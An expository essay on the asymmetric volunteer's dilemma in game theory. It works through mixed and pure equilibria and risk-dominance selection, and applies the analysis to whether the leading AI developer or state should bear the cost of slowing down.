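# Volunteer's dilemmas with unequal players, and whether the strongest should bear the burden of restraint

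## The volunteer's dilemma when players are unequal

The volunteer's dilemma is a model from game theory in which any one member of a group can secure a good for everybody by making a sacrifice. Each player values the good more than the sacrifice, so each would rather act than see nobody act, but would most prefer that someone else act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and linked it to "diffusion of responsibility", the finding by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when there are more of them.

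GameTheory.net's glossary entry *Volunteer's Dilemma* repeats William Poundstone's example of a power cut. A whole neighbourhood loses its electricity, and the company will send someone as soon as one household calls. Calling is a small nuisance, and each household can hope that a neighbour is already doing it. If they all wait for someone else to call, the power stays off.

The households in that story are alike, but the members of a group often differ, and it can then seem that whoever is best placed to volunteer should do so. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI), where the volunteer's sacrifice would be to slow down.

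### The payoffs

Each of N players decides, without consulting the others, whether to act or to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving its cost to someone else. Write U for a player's benefit from the good and K for the cost of acting, with U greater than K and K greater than zero. The payoffs to any one player are then:

| | Nobody else acts | At least one other player acts |
|---|---|---|
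| **Act** | U − K | U − K |
| **Free-ride** | 0 | U |

A player who acts gets U − K whatever the others do. If two players act, each loses the full K, but the second action adds no benefit.

Acting is better in the left-hand column, since U − K is more than zero, but free-riding is better in the right-hand column, since U is more than U − K. Neither choice is best in all cases, so a player has to guess what the others will do. No guess is needed in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is what game theorists call dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, has a three-player version of the volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1.5. A volunteer always gets 2.5, and a free-rider gets either 4 or nothing.

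Diekmann labelled the two choices C and D, for cooperation and defection, and most later writers have kept the labels. These labels can mislead readers used to the prisoner's dilemma, because in this game the group does best when exactly one player cooperates, and any further cooperation is wasted.

With two players the game is a form of chicken. Two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can volunteer by swerving. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst result for both is that neither does. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2024) draws this comparison for a variant in which volunteers split the cost. In Diekmann's version each volunteer bears the full cost, so a driver who swerves does equally well whether or not the other does too. Textbook chicken usually makes swerving together slightly better than swerving alone, but this doesn't change either driver's best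 reply.

### Stable outcomes

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a pure equilibrium each player takes a definite action, and in this game exactly one player always acts while the rest free-ride. If nobody acts, any player would gain by acting, and if two act, either would gain by stopping. When exactly one acts, that player would lose the good by stopping, and the others would take on the burden of acting without gaining anything.

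Any of the N players can be the one who volunteers, so there are N pure equilibria, and each player likes least the one in which they volunteer. The game is difficult because players who can't talk to one another have no obvious way of settling on the same equilibrium. They all agree that there should be one volunteer, but when the players are identical, their payoffs give them no basis for choosing who it should be.

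The alternative is a mixed equilibrium, in which players act with certain probabilities. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) states that in such an equilibrium, every action a player takes with positive probability must be a best response to what the others are doing. The other players' probabilities must therefore make a player who sometimes acts and sometimes free-rides indifferent between the two. If every player has the same U and K, the only symmetric mixed equilibrium is for each to free-ride with probability (K/U)^(1/(N−1)), so each player acts less often in a larger group.

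The effect is large enough to worry about. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, calculated it for a benefit of 50 and a cost of 25. In a pair, each player acts half the time. In a group of five, each acts about 16% of the time, and the chance that anyone acts drops from 75% to 58%. These figures are the baseline for identical players.

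### A strong player and a weak one

*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) lets benefits and costs differ between players. One of its pairings serves as the running example. Both players value the good at 100, but acting costs the strong player 20 and the weak player 80. Each cell below lists the strong player's payoff first, and an asterisk marks a pure equilibrium.

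| | Weak player acts | Weak player free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong player acts** | 80, 20 | **80, 100 \*** |
| **Strong player free-rides** | **100, 20 \*** | 0, 0 |

The top right-hand and bottom left-hand cells are equally stable. In the top right-hand cell, which most people would pick on sight, the strong player acts at a cost of 20. In the bottom left-hand cell, the weak player does the same job at a cost of 80. If the strong player does nothing, the weak player gets 20 by acting and nothing by refusing. If the weak player acts, the strong player would lose 20 points by joining in. Inequality by itself therefore doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, even when one player's cost is four times the other's.

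Neither of the two pure equilibria is better for both players. Moving from the bottom left to the top right raises the weak player's payoff from 20 to 100 but lowers the strong player's from 100 to 80. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which, oddly, the strong player is less likely to act than the weak player.

### What "strongest" can mean

People who say the strongest should go first may mean any of several things, and these can point to different players.

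One player may have a lower cost of acting than the others. In Diekmann's example, three bystanders see someone drowning in a lake, and only one of them can swim. Another example is a price cartel in which a member has undercut the agreed price and one firm can punish it more cheaply than the others can.

The strongest player can also be the one with the highest stake in the good. In the power cut, a phone call costs every household the same, but one has a full freezer and so more to lose. Diekmann counts both a lower cost K and a higher benefit U as strength.

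Strength can also mean capability, or who is furthest ahead, which is the usual meaning in writing about AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that develop a technology under a shared risk of disaster, and call the firm with the higher capability the "leader". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly model two states, a "Frontrunner" and a "Laggard". They treat the gap in capability and the loss from a catastrophe as separate variables, which seems right, because neither follows from the other. A developer's lead is much weaker evidence about what it would lose by slowing down than a swimmer's medals are about K in the lake. The leader may have more room to slow down, or it may have the most to give up.

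The last meaning of strength is the ability to endure the bad outcome. In the game, a household with its own generator is in a weak position, although most people would call it strong because it can outwait the whole street. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) starts every player at a payoff of 1, subtracts c from anyone who volunteers and subtracts a from everyone if the good fails to appear. It points out that one could as well count a benefit when the good is there. When one volunteer is enough, the two descriptions are the same game, with a in the place of U and c in the place of K. So a player whom the bad outcome hardly hurts has a low U. Suppose the household with the freezer would lose 100 in a blackout, the household with the generator would lose 25, and a call costs either of them 20. Both have a reason to call, but the second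 has very little. If it would lose only 10, it would have no reason to call and would no longer face a dilemma.

The ratio U/K captures the first two meanings and the reverse of the fourth. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability r that nobody else will act. Acting yields U − K for certain, and free-riding yields U with probability 1 − r, so acting is better when r is greater than K/U. The higher a player's U/K, the lower this threshold. In the running example, the strong player should act if it sees more than a 20% chance that the weak one won't, while the weak player should act only if it sees more than an 80% chance that the strong one won't.

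The literature isn't entirely consistent on how to identify the strongest player. Przepiorka and Diekmann at one point describe the strongest player as the one with the largest difference between U and K. In their experiment everyone has the same U, so the difference and the ratio identify the same person, but in other cases they may not. A player with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50 has a difference of 50 but a ratio of only 2, and acts only when the chance of being left alone with the problem is above one half. A player with a benefit of 60 and a cost of 15 has a smaller difference, 45, but a ratio of 4, and acts once that chance passes one quarter. The ratio also has the advantage that, unlike the difference, it doesn't depend on the units used to measure a player's payoffs.

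"Strong player" will therefore mean the player with the highest U/K, and "weak player" one with a lower ratio. "Leader" will mean the most capable developer or state in a race. Using one word for both would make every result about strong players seem to apply to leaders. Whether the leader is the strong player is an empirical question and, for AI, a disputed one.

### Restraint as volunteering

Restraint is slowing, delaying or forgoing an advance in order to lower a risk that everyone shares. It can be treated as volunteering, with the lower risk as the good provided. U is the value of the lower risk to the party that holds back, K is the revenue and position it gives up, and the free-riders are the rivals who continue at full speed while also benefiting from the somewhat lower risk.

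A recent case for comparison is the AI developer Anthropic, which in November 2026 delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and writes that it has often sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The size of K is hard to judge from a chief executive's account of his own company's sacrifices. The benefit is also not purely shared. Amodei gave the main reasons for the delay as better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the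 files needed to run a copy), and a company has its own reasons to guard those.

Hoping that somebody else will volunteer is more common than volunteering. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who urge governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint because they doubt they can safely slow down on their own. These appeals fit a volunteer's dilemma, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games everyone would be glad to see a rival slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had used the second framing some weeks earlier.

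A developer that is certain nobody else will hold back does so itself in a volunteer's dilemma, but races in a prisoner's dilemma because racing is dominant. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the claim that racing is dominant as a central tenet of the case for racing, and disputes it. Which game the developers are in depends on whether U exceeds K for a party that restrains itself alone, and on whether one party's restraint is enough to deliver the good. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, doubts that a single lab's restraint would be. Formal work does find lopsided outcomes, though. In one of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues distinguish, the stable result is that the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

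The game simplifies in other ways too. Its players choose once whether to act, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can choose any speed from a standstill to a flat-out race and change it at any time. A volunteer in Diekmann's game also can't take the act back, whereas Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by one leading lab that could end if the other labs didn't follow. The lab would move staff to alignment and product work during the pause. Such a pause is partly an attempt to get the other labs to pause too, which has no counterpart in a game where one volunteer is enough.

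With those reservations, the game turns a loose intuition about the duties of the strong into two questions. One is whether the strongest player would hold back, which is a question for theory and evidence, and the other is whether it should. The running example shows why answering the first doesn't answer the second. If the points are money, the pair gets 180 in total when the strong player acts and only 120 when the weak one does, which is a good reason to want the strong player to act. But the strong player then gets 80 and the weak one 100, even though the strong player did nothing to deserve the smaller share and was merely able to help at a lower cost.

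## Why the strong player acts least when everyone randomises

In the running example, securing a good worth 100 to each player costs the strong player 20 and the weak player 80. In the mixed equilibrium, the strong player acts 20% of the time and the weak player 80%. This result is counterintuitive, but it follows because every mixed equilibrium requires each player to be indifferent between acting and not acting.

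### Deriving the probabilities

Write q_i for the probability that player i free-rides. The chance that nobody else acts is then the product of the others' q. Acting is the better choice when this chance is above the player's K/U, and free-riding when it is below, so a player will randomise only when the chance sits exactly on that threshold. This gives one condition for each player:

product of the others' q = K_i/U_i

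With two players, each player's q must equal the other's K/U. The strong player's K/U is 0.2, so the weak player's q is 0.2 and the weak player acts 80% of the time. The weak player's K/U is 0.8, so the strong player's q is 0.8 and the strong player acts 20% of the time.

With N players there are N conditions, and the way to solve them is to multiply them all together. Each q appears in every condition except its own player's, so it appears N − 1 times. If Q is the product of all the q's, which is the chance that nobody at all acts, the left-hand sides multiply to Q^(N−1). Hence:

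Q = (product over all j of K_j/U_j)^(1/(N−1))

Q is also player i's own q times the product of the others', and that product is K_i/U_i. Dividing by it gives the formula in Diekmann's 1993 paper:

q_i = (U_i/K_i) × Q

The group gets the good with probability 1 − Q. Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, give this expression but label it the probability that nobody volunteers. The label is wrong, because when costs are equal, this expression and their own formula for identical players add up to one.

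In the running example Q is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the good appears 84% of the time. The weak player acts alone in 64% of cases, both act in 16%, and the strong player acts alone in only 4%. The average payoffs are 80 for the strong player and 20 for the weak one, and their total of 100 is less than the pair gets in either pure equilibrium.

### Why a lower cost means acting less

In the two-player game, a player's own benefit and cost have no effect on its own probability of acting. In two of the pairings in Diekmann's paper, the good is worth 100 to each player and acting costs the weak player 50. Acting costs the strong player 40 in the first pairing and 10 in the second. The strong player acts half the time in both. The weak player acts 60% of the time in the first and 90% in the second, although its own benefit and cost are the same in both.

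When both players randomise, each acts with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting. The strong player's lower cost makes it more willing to act at any given risk that the weak player won't, so the weak player must act more often to keep it indifferent. The weak player will consider acting only if the strong player usually does nothing.

The same reasoning works in larger groups. Any two players who both randomise face the same third parties, so any difference in their risk that nobody else acts must come from each other. The strong player has the lower threshold and must run the lower risk, so the weak player must be more likely to act. In these larger groups, a player's own cost does affect its own probability of acting, but a lower cost makes it less likely to act. When the cost falls, the others as a group must act more to keep that player indifferent,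 and it must then act less to keep each of them indifferent.

Diekmann's price cartel, in which one firm can punish more cheaply than the others, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that five firms could punish the member that broke the agreement, that the agreed price is worth 100 to each, and that punishing costs one firm 40 and the other four 50. The product of the five K/U ratios is 0.4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.025, and its fourth root, Q, is about 0.398. The firm with the lowest cost free-rides with probability 0.398/0.4, or 0.994, so it acts about 0.6% of the time. Each of the others free-rides with probability 0.398/0.5 and acts about 20.5% of the time. If punishing cost all five firms 50, each would act about 16% of the time. Lowering one firm's cost from 50 to 40 therefore reduces how often it punishes from roughly one violation in six to one in 170.

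Diekmann remarks that in the drowning example, the mixed equilibrium has the non-swimmers jump into the lake while the swimmer stays on the bank. Suppose a rescue is worth 100 to each of three bystanders, and jumping in reduces the swimmer's payoff by 20 and each non-swimmer's by 40. The swimmer then jumps in 10.6% of the time and each non-swimmer 55.3%, and the victim gets help 82% of the time. Without the swimmer, the two non-swimmers would each jump in 60% of the time, and the victim would get help 84% of the time. So the arrival of the person best able to help makes help slightly less likely. Any newcomer has this effect, provided that everybody randomises both before and after.

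### When not everyone can randomise

Suppose the non-swimmers in that example were worse at rescuing people, so that jumping in cost them 60 each. Q would then be the square root of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, about 0.268. Dividing that by the swimmer's ratio of 0.2 gives the swimmer a free-riding probability of 134%, which is impossible, so this game has no fully mixed equilibrium.

Diekmann noted that the formula gives an equilibrium only if every q lies between zero and one, and that this always holds when there are two players or when all players are alike. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, found the exact condition for groups that contain two types of player. If m of the N players are strong (S) and the rest are weak (W), a fully mixed equilibrium exists if and only if:

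(U_W/K_W)^(N−m) > (U_S/K_S)^(N−m−1)

With one strong and one weak player, the right-hand side is 1, so the condition always holds. With one strong and two weak players, the square of the weak players' ratio must exceed the strong player's ratio. This holds when the non-swimmers' cost is 40, because 2.5 squared is 6.25, which is more than the swimmer's ratio of 5. It fails when their cost is 60, because 1.67 squared is only about 2.8.

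The condition fails because the weak players have become too reluctant. Even if the swimmer never jumped in, each non-swimmer would stay on the bank 60% of the time, so the risk that neither acted would be 36%. That is above the swimmer's 20% threshold, so the swimmer would want to act. If the swimmer sometimes did act, the non-swimmers would be even less willing to, which would raise the risk further above the threshold, so the swimmer can never become indifferent.

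Larger groups make the condition harder to meet. The five-firm cartel only just meets it, since 2⁴ is 16 and 2.5³ is 15.625, which is why the cheapest punisher's probability is so close to zero. With a sixth firm whose cost is 50, the first number becomes 32 and the second about 39, so the fully mixed equilibrium disappears. The paradox in its original form therefore needs a strong player who isn't much stronger than the rest, especially in a big group. It doesn't arise for a lifeguard among people who can barely swim, which is probably what most readers of the swimmer example imagine.

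Other mixed equilibria can survive. Kawagoe and colleagues point out that nobody can act for certain while others randomise, because the others would then free-ride. In any equilibrium that is neither pure nor fully mixed, at least two players must randomise and the rest must never act. The randomisers' probabilities must satisfy the formula applied to them alone, and each inactive player must prefer not to act. This preference requires that the chance of nobody else acting, which is the product of the other players' q, be no greater than the inactive player's K/U.

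The table applies both tests to the two versions of the three-player game. The percentages are probabilities of acting.

| Who randomises | Costs 20, 40, 40 | Costs 20, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Strong 10.6%, each weak 55.3% | No equilibrium |
| The two weak players only | Each weak 60% | No equilibrium |
| The strong player and one weak player | Strong 60%, active weak 80% | Strong 40%, active weak 80% |

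In the right-hand column, if only the two weak players randomise, each free-rides with probability 0.6, so the chance that neither acts is 0.36. This exceeds the strong player's ratio of 0.20, so the strong player won't stay idle. If the strong player and one weak player randomise, the strong one free-rides with probability 0.6 and the weak one with probability 0.2. The chance that neither acts is then 0.12, which is below the other weak player's ratio of 0.6, so that player stays idle. There are two such equilibria, because either weak player can be the idle one, and in both the group gets the good 88% of the time. The three pure equilibria also exist.

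The left-hand column has the same proportions as a game that Kawagoe and colleagues ran, with a benefit of 1,000 yen and costs of 200, 400 and 400. Their third proposition fails in the case in the right-hand column. It states that adding idle players to a fully mixed equilibrium of a smaller game always produces an equilibrium of the larger one. The proof checks whether the idle players are content to stay idle, but for an idle strong player it relies on the existence condition above, which may not hold when only weak players randomise. The condition holds in all three of the games with one strong and two weak players in their experiment, so the error doesn't affect the predictions they tested.

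The equilibrium in which the strong player never acts is more extreme than the one that troubled Diekmann. *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* (He, Wang and Li, 2014) notes that his analysis omits it. The paper studies one strong player among any number of identical weak ones, and finds that a single inequality determines both whether this equilibrium is stable and whether the fully mixed one can exist. This is consistent with the algebra: if only the N − 1 weak players randomise, the strong player can do no better than stay idle exactly when the condition of Kawagoe and colleagues holds or its two sides are equal.

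Randomising doesn't always favour the strong, though. Healy and Pate used groups of six in which volunteering cost three players $0.20 and three players $0.60, for a benefit of $1. This game has no fully mixed equilibrium, so their benchmark was an equilibrium in which each low-cost player acts about 55% of the time and the high-cost players never act. The reverse isn't an equilibrium. If only the high-cost players randomised, the chance that none of them acted would be about 46%, and a low-cost player does better by acting whenever that chance is above 20%. The general rule is that among players who randomise, the stronger ones act less often, but a weak player who doesn't randomise may act less than any of them.

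### Is the mixed equilibrium a credible prediction?

Diekmann called the result "very paradoxical" and doubted that people would behave this way. In the two-player games in his experiment, the stronger player acted more often than the weaker one. The theoretical case against the mixed equilibrium doesn't depend on these data, and much of it would apply even if the players were identical.

One weakness of the mixed equilibrium is that neither player gains from randomising. In the running example the strong player averages 80 and the weak player 20, which is exactly what each could guarantee by acting for certain. The strong player accepts a 16% chance of ending up with nothing in return for an average it could have had without any risk. Diekmann calls such an equilibrium "unprofitable". This isn't quite a reason to act for certain, because if both players did, either would gain by stopping.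 But it does make the mixed equilibrium unattractive. Each pure equilibrium makes one player better off and leaves the other no worse off, so two players who could talk briefly would agree on something else.

A more serious weakness is that no player has a reason to keep to its probabilities. As long as the weak player acts 80% of the time, the strong player has an average payoff of 80 whether it acts a fifth of the time, always or never. But the weak player is willing to randomise only if it expects the strong player to act exactly a fifth of the time. If the weak player believed the figure was 25%, its risk of being left alone would be 75%, which is below its threshold of 80%, and it should stop acting. The strong player's best reply would then be to act every time, so a misjudgement of five percentage points is enough to move the pair from the mixed equilibrium towards a pure one.

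The players also have to arrive at these exact probabilities without talking. In the two-player game, the strong player's 20% depends only on the weak player's cost and benefit, so each player has to ignore its own payoffs and work from the other's, which it knows less well. With three players there may be several mixed equilibria. When the costs are 20, 40 and 40, a strong player trying to play its part in one might act 60% of the time, 10.6% of the time or never, depending on which equilibrium the others expect.

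Kawagoe and colleagues partly defend the prediction with the parable of the Good Samaritan. A priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road, and a Samaritan stops to help, even though hostility between their peoples gives him more to lose by helping an Israelite. People with more to lose do sometimes step in while better-placed people walk past. But a single case in which the weak player acts fits equally well with the pure equilibrium in which the weak player always acts. The travellers also come by one after another, whereas the players in a volunteer's dilemma choose without knowing what the others have done.

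A better reply to the objections is that a mixed equilibrium needn't describe anyone tossing a coin. In *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, Osborne (2004) treats it as a steady pattern in large populations. For example, many strong players and many weak ones might meet in randomly drawn pairs. If a fifth of the strong players and four fifths of the weak players always act, and the rest never do, then every individual behaves predictably and nobody can gain by changing. This answers the complaint that people don't randomise, but it doesn't explain what would keep the fractions at those values, since each individual would do equally well by switching.

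Uncertainty about other people's payoffs partly fills that gap. Suppose that the strong player's cost is equally likely to be anything from 19 to 21 and the weak player's anything from 79 to 81, and that each knows only its own exact cost. In one equilibrium, the strong player acts if its cost is below about 19.4 and the weak player acts if its cost is below about 80.6. Each follows a definite rule and almost always has one strictly better choice. To anyone who can't see the exact costs, the players seem to randomise, with the strong player acting about 19% of the time and the weak player about 81%. Within each role, the players with the lowest costs act, as common sense would suggest, but the strong role as a whole still acts far less often than the weak one.

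*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* traces this view to the economist John Harsanyi and combines it with an older one, in which players mix to conceal what they will do. Concealment makes sense for a footballer taking a penalty, but it makes little sense in a volunteer's dilemma, where a player who has decided to free-ride would like the others to know, since that gives them a reason to act.

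The argument from uncertainty shows how unequal players could come to behave as the mixed equilibrium describes, but not why they would do so rather than play a pure equilibrium. Both pure equilibria survive the small variation in costs. If the weak player is sure that the strong one will act, it free-rides whether its cost is 79 or 81. For identical players, there is an argument for the mixed equilibrium. Diekmann notes that a theory whose answer can't depend on how the players are numbered has to choose it, because it is the only equilibrium that treats them all alike. That argument doesn't extend to unequal players, because their costs already distinguish them.

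## Why selection theories point to the strong player

The N pure equilibria, one for each possible lone volunteer, are all strongly stable because anyone who deviates alone ends up strictly worse off. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that such equilibria survive even the strictest tests for discarding implausible ones. In the running example, where the good is worth 100 to each player, both the equilibrium in which the weak player volunteers at a cost of 80 and the one in which the strong player volunteers at a cost of 20 pass these tests. Choosing between them requires a theory of equilibrium selection, which adds an assumption about how players form expectations of one another.

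### The payoff difference as a cue

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who can't communicate can still coordinate if one outcome, now usually called a focal point, stands out and each expects the others to notice it. Diekmann applies this idea to unequal volunteers, whose different payoffs can make one outcome stand out. If one of three bystanders can swim and all three know it, the swimmer expects the others to stay on the bank, and they expect the swimmer to jump in. These expectations are self-fulfilling because each bystander does best by doing what the others expect. Identical players need some other convention. Przepiorka (2021) reports that in repeated play they tend to take turns, whereas if one player loses less by volunteering than the others, that player becomes the regular volunteer.

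In some games one equilibrium is better for everybody, and the players can find it by imagining what they would agree on if they could talk. Van Damme and Carlsson are wary of that argument, which they think comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one. It doesn't work in a volunteer's dilemma, because each player would argue for an equilibrium in which somebody else volunteers. The players can coordinate only by using the difference between them, and they must all interpret it the same way. This is easy when only one bystander can swim. It is harder in a power cut if one household has a full freezer and another has a telephone to hand, because Schelling's idea includes no rule for choosing between the player with more to lose and the player who can volunteer more easily.

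### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten supplied such a rule in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Risk dominance favours the equilibrium from which mistaken deviations cost the players more, measured by the product of their losses. In the running example the losses are:

| | Strong player's loss from deviating | Weak player's loss from deviating | Product |
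|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the strong player acts** | 80 (from 80 to 0) | 80 (from 100 to 20) | 6,400 |
| **Only the weak player acts** | 20 (from 100 to 80) | 20 (from 20 to 0) | 400 |

The equilibrium in which the strong player acts wins by sixteen to one.

The general condition takes two lines. A volunteer who stops acting loses U − K, and a free-rider who needlessly acts loses K. The equilibrium in which player 1 acts therefore risk-dominates the one in which player 2 acts if:

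(U_1 − K_1) × K_2 > (U_2 − K_2) × K_1

Multiplying out puts K_1K_2 on both sides with a minus sign, so it cancels and leaves U_1K_2 > U_2K_1, or:

U_1/K_1 > U_2/K_2

So in any two-player game, risk dominance selects the player with the higher ratio of benefit to cost.

One reason to multiply the losses is that the products measure how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. The strong player acts if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the weak one won't, and the weak player free-rides if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the strong one will act. Suppose each player's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, independently of the other's. The strong player alone would then act 64% of the time and the weak player alone 4% of the time, which are the two products divided by 100 × 100. In the remaining 32% of cases, either both would act or neither would.

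Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule for two-player games from axioms. One axiom is that changing the payoffs makes no difference if everyone's best replies stay the same, so we can rescale each player's payoffs to make the benefit 1 and the cost K/U. Another is that neither equilibrium dominates if the rescaled game is symmetric. A third is that making an equilibrium more attractive to one player shifts dominance towards it. Lowering a player's K/U does this for the equilibrium in which that player acts.

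The right kind of uncertainty about payoffs leads to the same answer. When each player's cost varies independently and only that player sees it, the pure equilibria and the mixed one can all survive. Van Damme and Carlsson assume instead that each player gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the same number. They had shown earlier that this is enough to select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games.

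Suppose that in a volunteer's dilemma the good is worth 100 to each of two players, acting costs the first player x and the second 100 − x, and each sees x with a small error. If x were below zero, the first player would act whatever happened, and the second, whose cost would exceed 100, never would. If the first player sees a value just above zero, there is about an even chance that the second has seen a lower value, perhaps one below zero, and will free-ride. An even chance that the other player won't act is more than enough reason to act when acting costs almost nothing. Once both players know this, the same reasoning applies to slightly higher values, and so on up to 50, where an even chance no longer justifies the cost. The same argument with the roles reversed runs down from 100 to 50. In the running example x is 20, so the first player acts and the second free-rides.

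This requires both players to think that x could be below zero or above 100. If both know that x is between 15 and 25, the argument cannot start, and both pure equilibria remain.

Harsanyi and Selten's full theory applies risk dominance only after checking for an equilibrium that is better for everyone. They admitted that this order was hard to justify, but it doesn't matter here because no pure equilibrium of a volunteer's dilemma is better for everyone than another. The strong player has some reason to resent the result, and Diekmann describes strong players as "exploited" by their weak co-players. Whether that is unfair is an ethical question that selection theories don't address.

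### The best ratio may not be the lowest cost

Suppose player A values the good at 100 points and must give up 40 to secure it, while player B values it at 60 and must give up 30. The ratio of value to sacrifice is 2.5 for A and 2 for B. The product of the players' losses from deviating is 60 × 30 = 1,800 when A acts and 30 × 40 = 1,200 when B acts, so risk dominance selects A, even though A gives up more. If the points were money, this choice would be wasteful, because the pair would get 120 in total if A acted and 130 if B did. Risk dominance is a theory of what players will expect of each other, and it doesn't always select the volunteer who gives up the least.

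If B's cost falls to 20, B's ratio rises to 3. The products become 60 × 20 = 1,200 when A acts and 40 × 40 = 1,600 when B acts, so the selection switches to B. But A still has the larger net gain from acting, 60 against B's 40.

If we measure strength by net gain, as some writers do, risk dominance can select the weaker player. In one of the two-player games that Kawagoe and colleagues ran, one player could spend 200 yen to gain 350 and the other 400 yen to gain 600. The first has the better ratio, 1.75 against 1.5, but the smaller net gain, 150 yen against 200. Risk dominance selects the first player, by 60,000 to 40,000.

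### Larger groups

A theorem about market entry covers larger groups. Selten and Güth (1979), in *Equilibrium point selection in a class of market entry games*, studied firms that each decide whether to enter a market. According to Diekmann, they proved that Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the equilibrium in which the firms with the lowest entry costs enter. A volunteer's dilemma with equal benefits is mathematically a game of this type, with volunteering in place of entering, so the theory selects the equilibrium in which only the player with the lowest cost volunteers.

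The theorem requires that all the costs differ and that no two separate pairs of players have the same total cost. It therefore doesn't cover one good swimmer among several equally poor ones, the case Diekmann cared about most. Selten sent him a sketch of a proof for that case, and Diekmann printed it in a footnote.

The main step in the sketch is to compare the pure equilibria two at a time. Take three bystanders who each value a rescue at 100, with a cost of 20 for the swimmer and 40 for each non-swimmer. Only two people act differently between the equilibrium in which the swimmer acts and the one in which a particular non-swimmer acts. The third stays on the bank in both, so the comparison reduces to a two-player game. The products are 3,200 (80 × 40) for the swimmer's equilibrium and 1,200 (60 × 20) for the non-swimmer's. The products are the same when the swimmer's equilibrium is compared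 with the only other pure equilibrium, in which the other non-swimmer acts, so the theory selects the swimmer's.

Güth's *Equilibrium Selection by Unilateral Deviation Stability* (1992) extends Harsanyi and Selten's axioms beyond two-player games, and Kawagoe and colleagues apply its method to volunteer's dilemmas. For any two equilibria, they identify the players who behave differently in them and set up a two-player game for each pair of those players, holding everyone else's action fixed. In each game they divide the first equilibrium's product of losses by the second's, then multiply the results together. If the final product is above 1, the first equilibrium dominates. Two pure equilibria of a volunteer's dilemma differ only in who volunteers, so there is only one pair and the condition is again U_1/K_1 > U_2/K_2. Kawagoe and colleagues use this to prove that, in a group with two types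 of player, any equilibrium in which a strong player volunteers dominates any in which a weak player does.

### When several players are equally strong

That proof eliminates the weak players, but it doesn't produce a volunteer unless there is exactly one strong player. Suppose two of the three bystanders can swim, with costs of 20, 20 and 40. Either swimmer beats the non-swimmer by 3,200 to 1,200, but the swimmers tie with each other, each with a product of 80 × 20 = 1,600. The payoffs rule out the non-swimmer but don't determine which swimmer should jump in, so the two swimmers still face the original dilemma. Schelling's cue fails in the same way, unless something other than the payoffs distinguishes the swimmers, such as one standing closer to the water.

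Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives a strange answer in this case. According to the second half of Selten's sketch, it selects the equilibrium in which the non-swimmer jumps in. Each swimmer's equilibrium beats the non-swimmer's at first, but the two swimmers' equilibria are tied, and the theory can't choose between them because it must treat identical players identically. It therefore replaces them with a single equilibrium that treats the swimmers alike. The theory then brings back the non-swimmer's equilibrium for a second comparison, which it wins.

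This game has two mixed equilibria that treat the swimmers alike, but the sketch considers only one of them as the possible replacement. For these costs, the procedure leads to the other, in which each swimmer acts 80% of the time and the non-swimmer never acts. The conclusion still holds, because the non-swimmer's equilibrium beats this one too. In the mixed equilibrium, the swimmers are indifferent between jumping and waiting, so if they suspect at all that the non-swimmer might jump, they prefer to wait, and if both wait, the non-swimmer has to act.

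So the theory can select the weakest member of a group just because that member is the only one it can single out. I doubt real bystanders would reason this way, and I would treat the result as a defect of the procedure rather than a prediction. But it shows how much the usual conclusion depends on there being one strong player. For AI, the argument would apply only if a single developer or state clearly had the best ratio.

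Risk dominance is also hard to apply when costs are nearly equal. If two players value the good at 100 and their costs are 20 and 21, the products are 80 × 21 = 1,680 and 79 × 20 = 1,580, so risk dominance selects the first player just as firmly as it would if the second player's cost were 80. Players who can only estimate each other's costs would then have almost no way to tell which of them it selects.

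### Group size

Adding more weak players never changes the selected outcome, because each comparison between two players assumes that all the others do nothing. In Diekmann's price cartel, where the agreed price is worth 100 to each firm, punishing a violation costs one firm 40 and each of the others 50. The first firm wins every comparison by 60 × 50 = 3,000 to 50 × 40 = 2,000, whether there are two firms or fifty.

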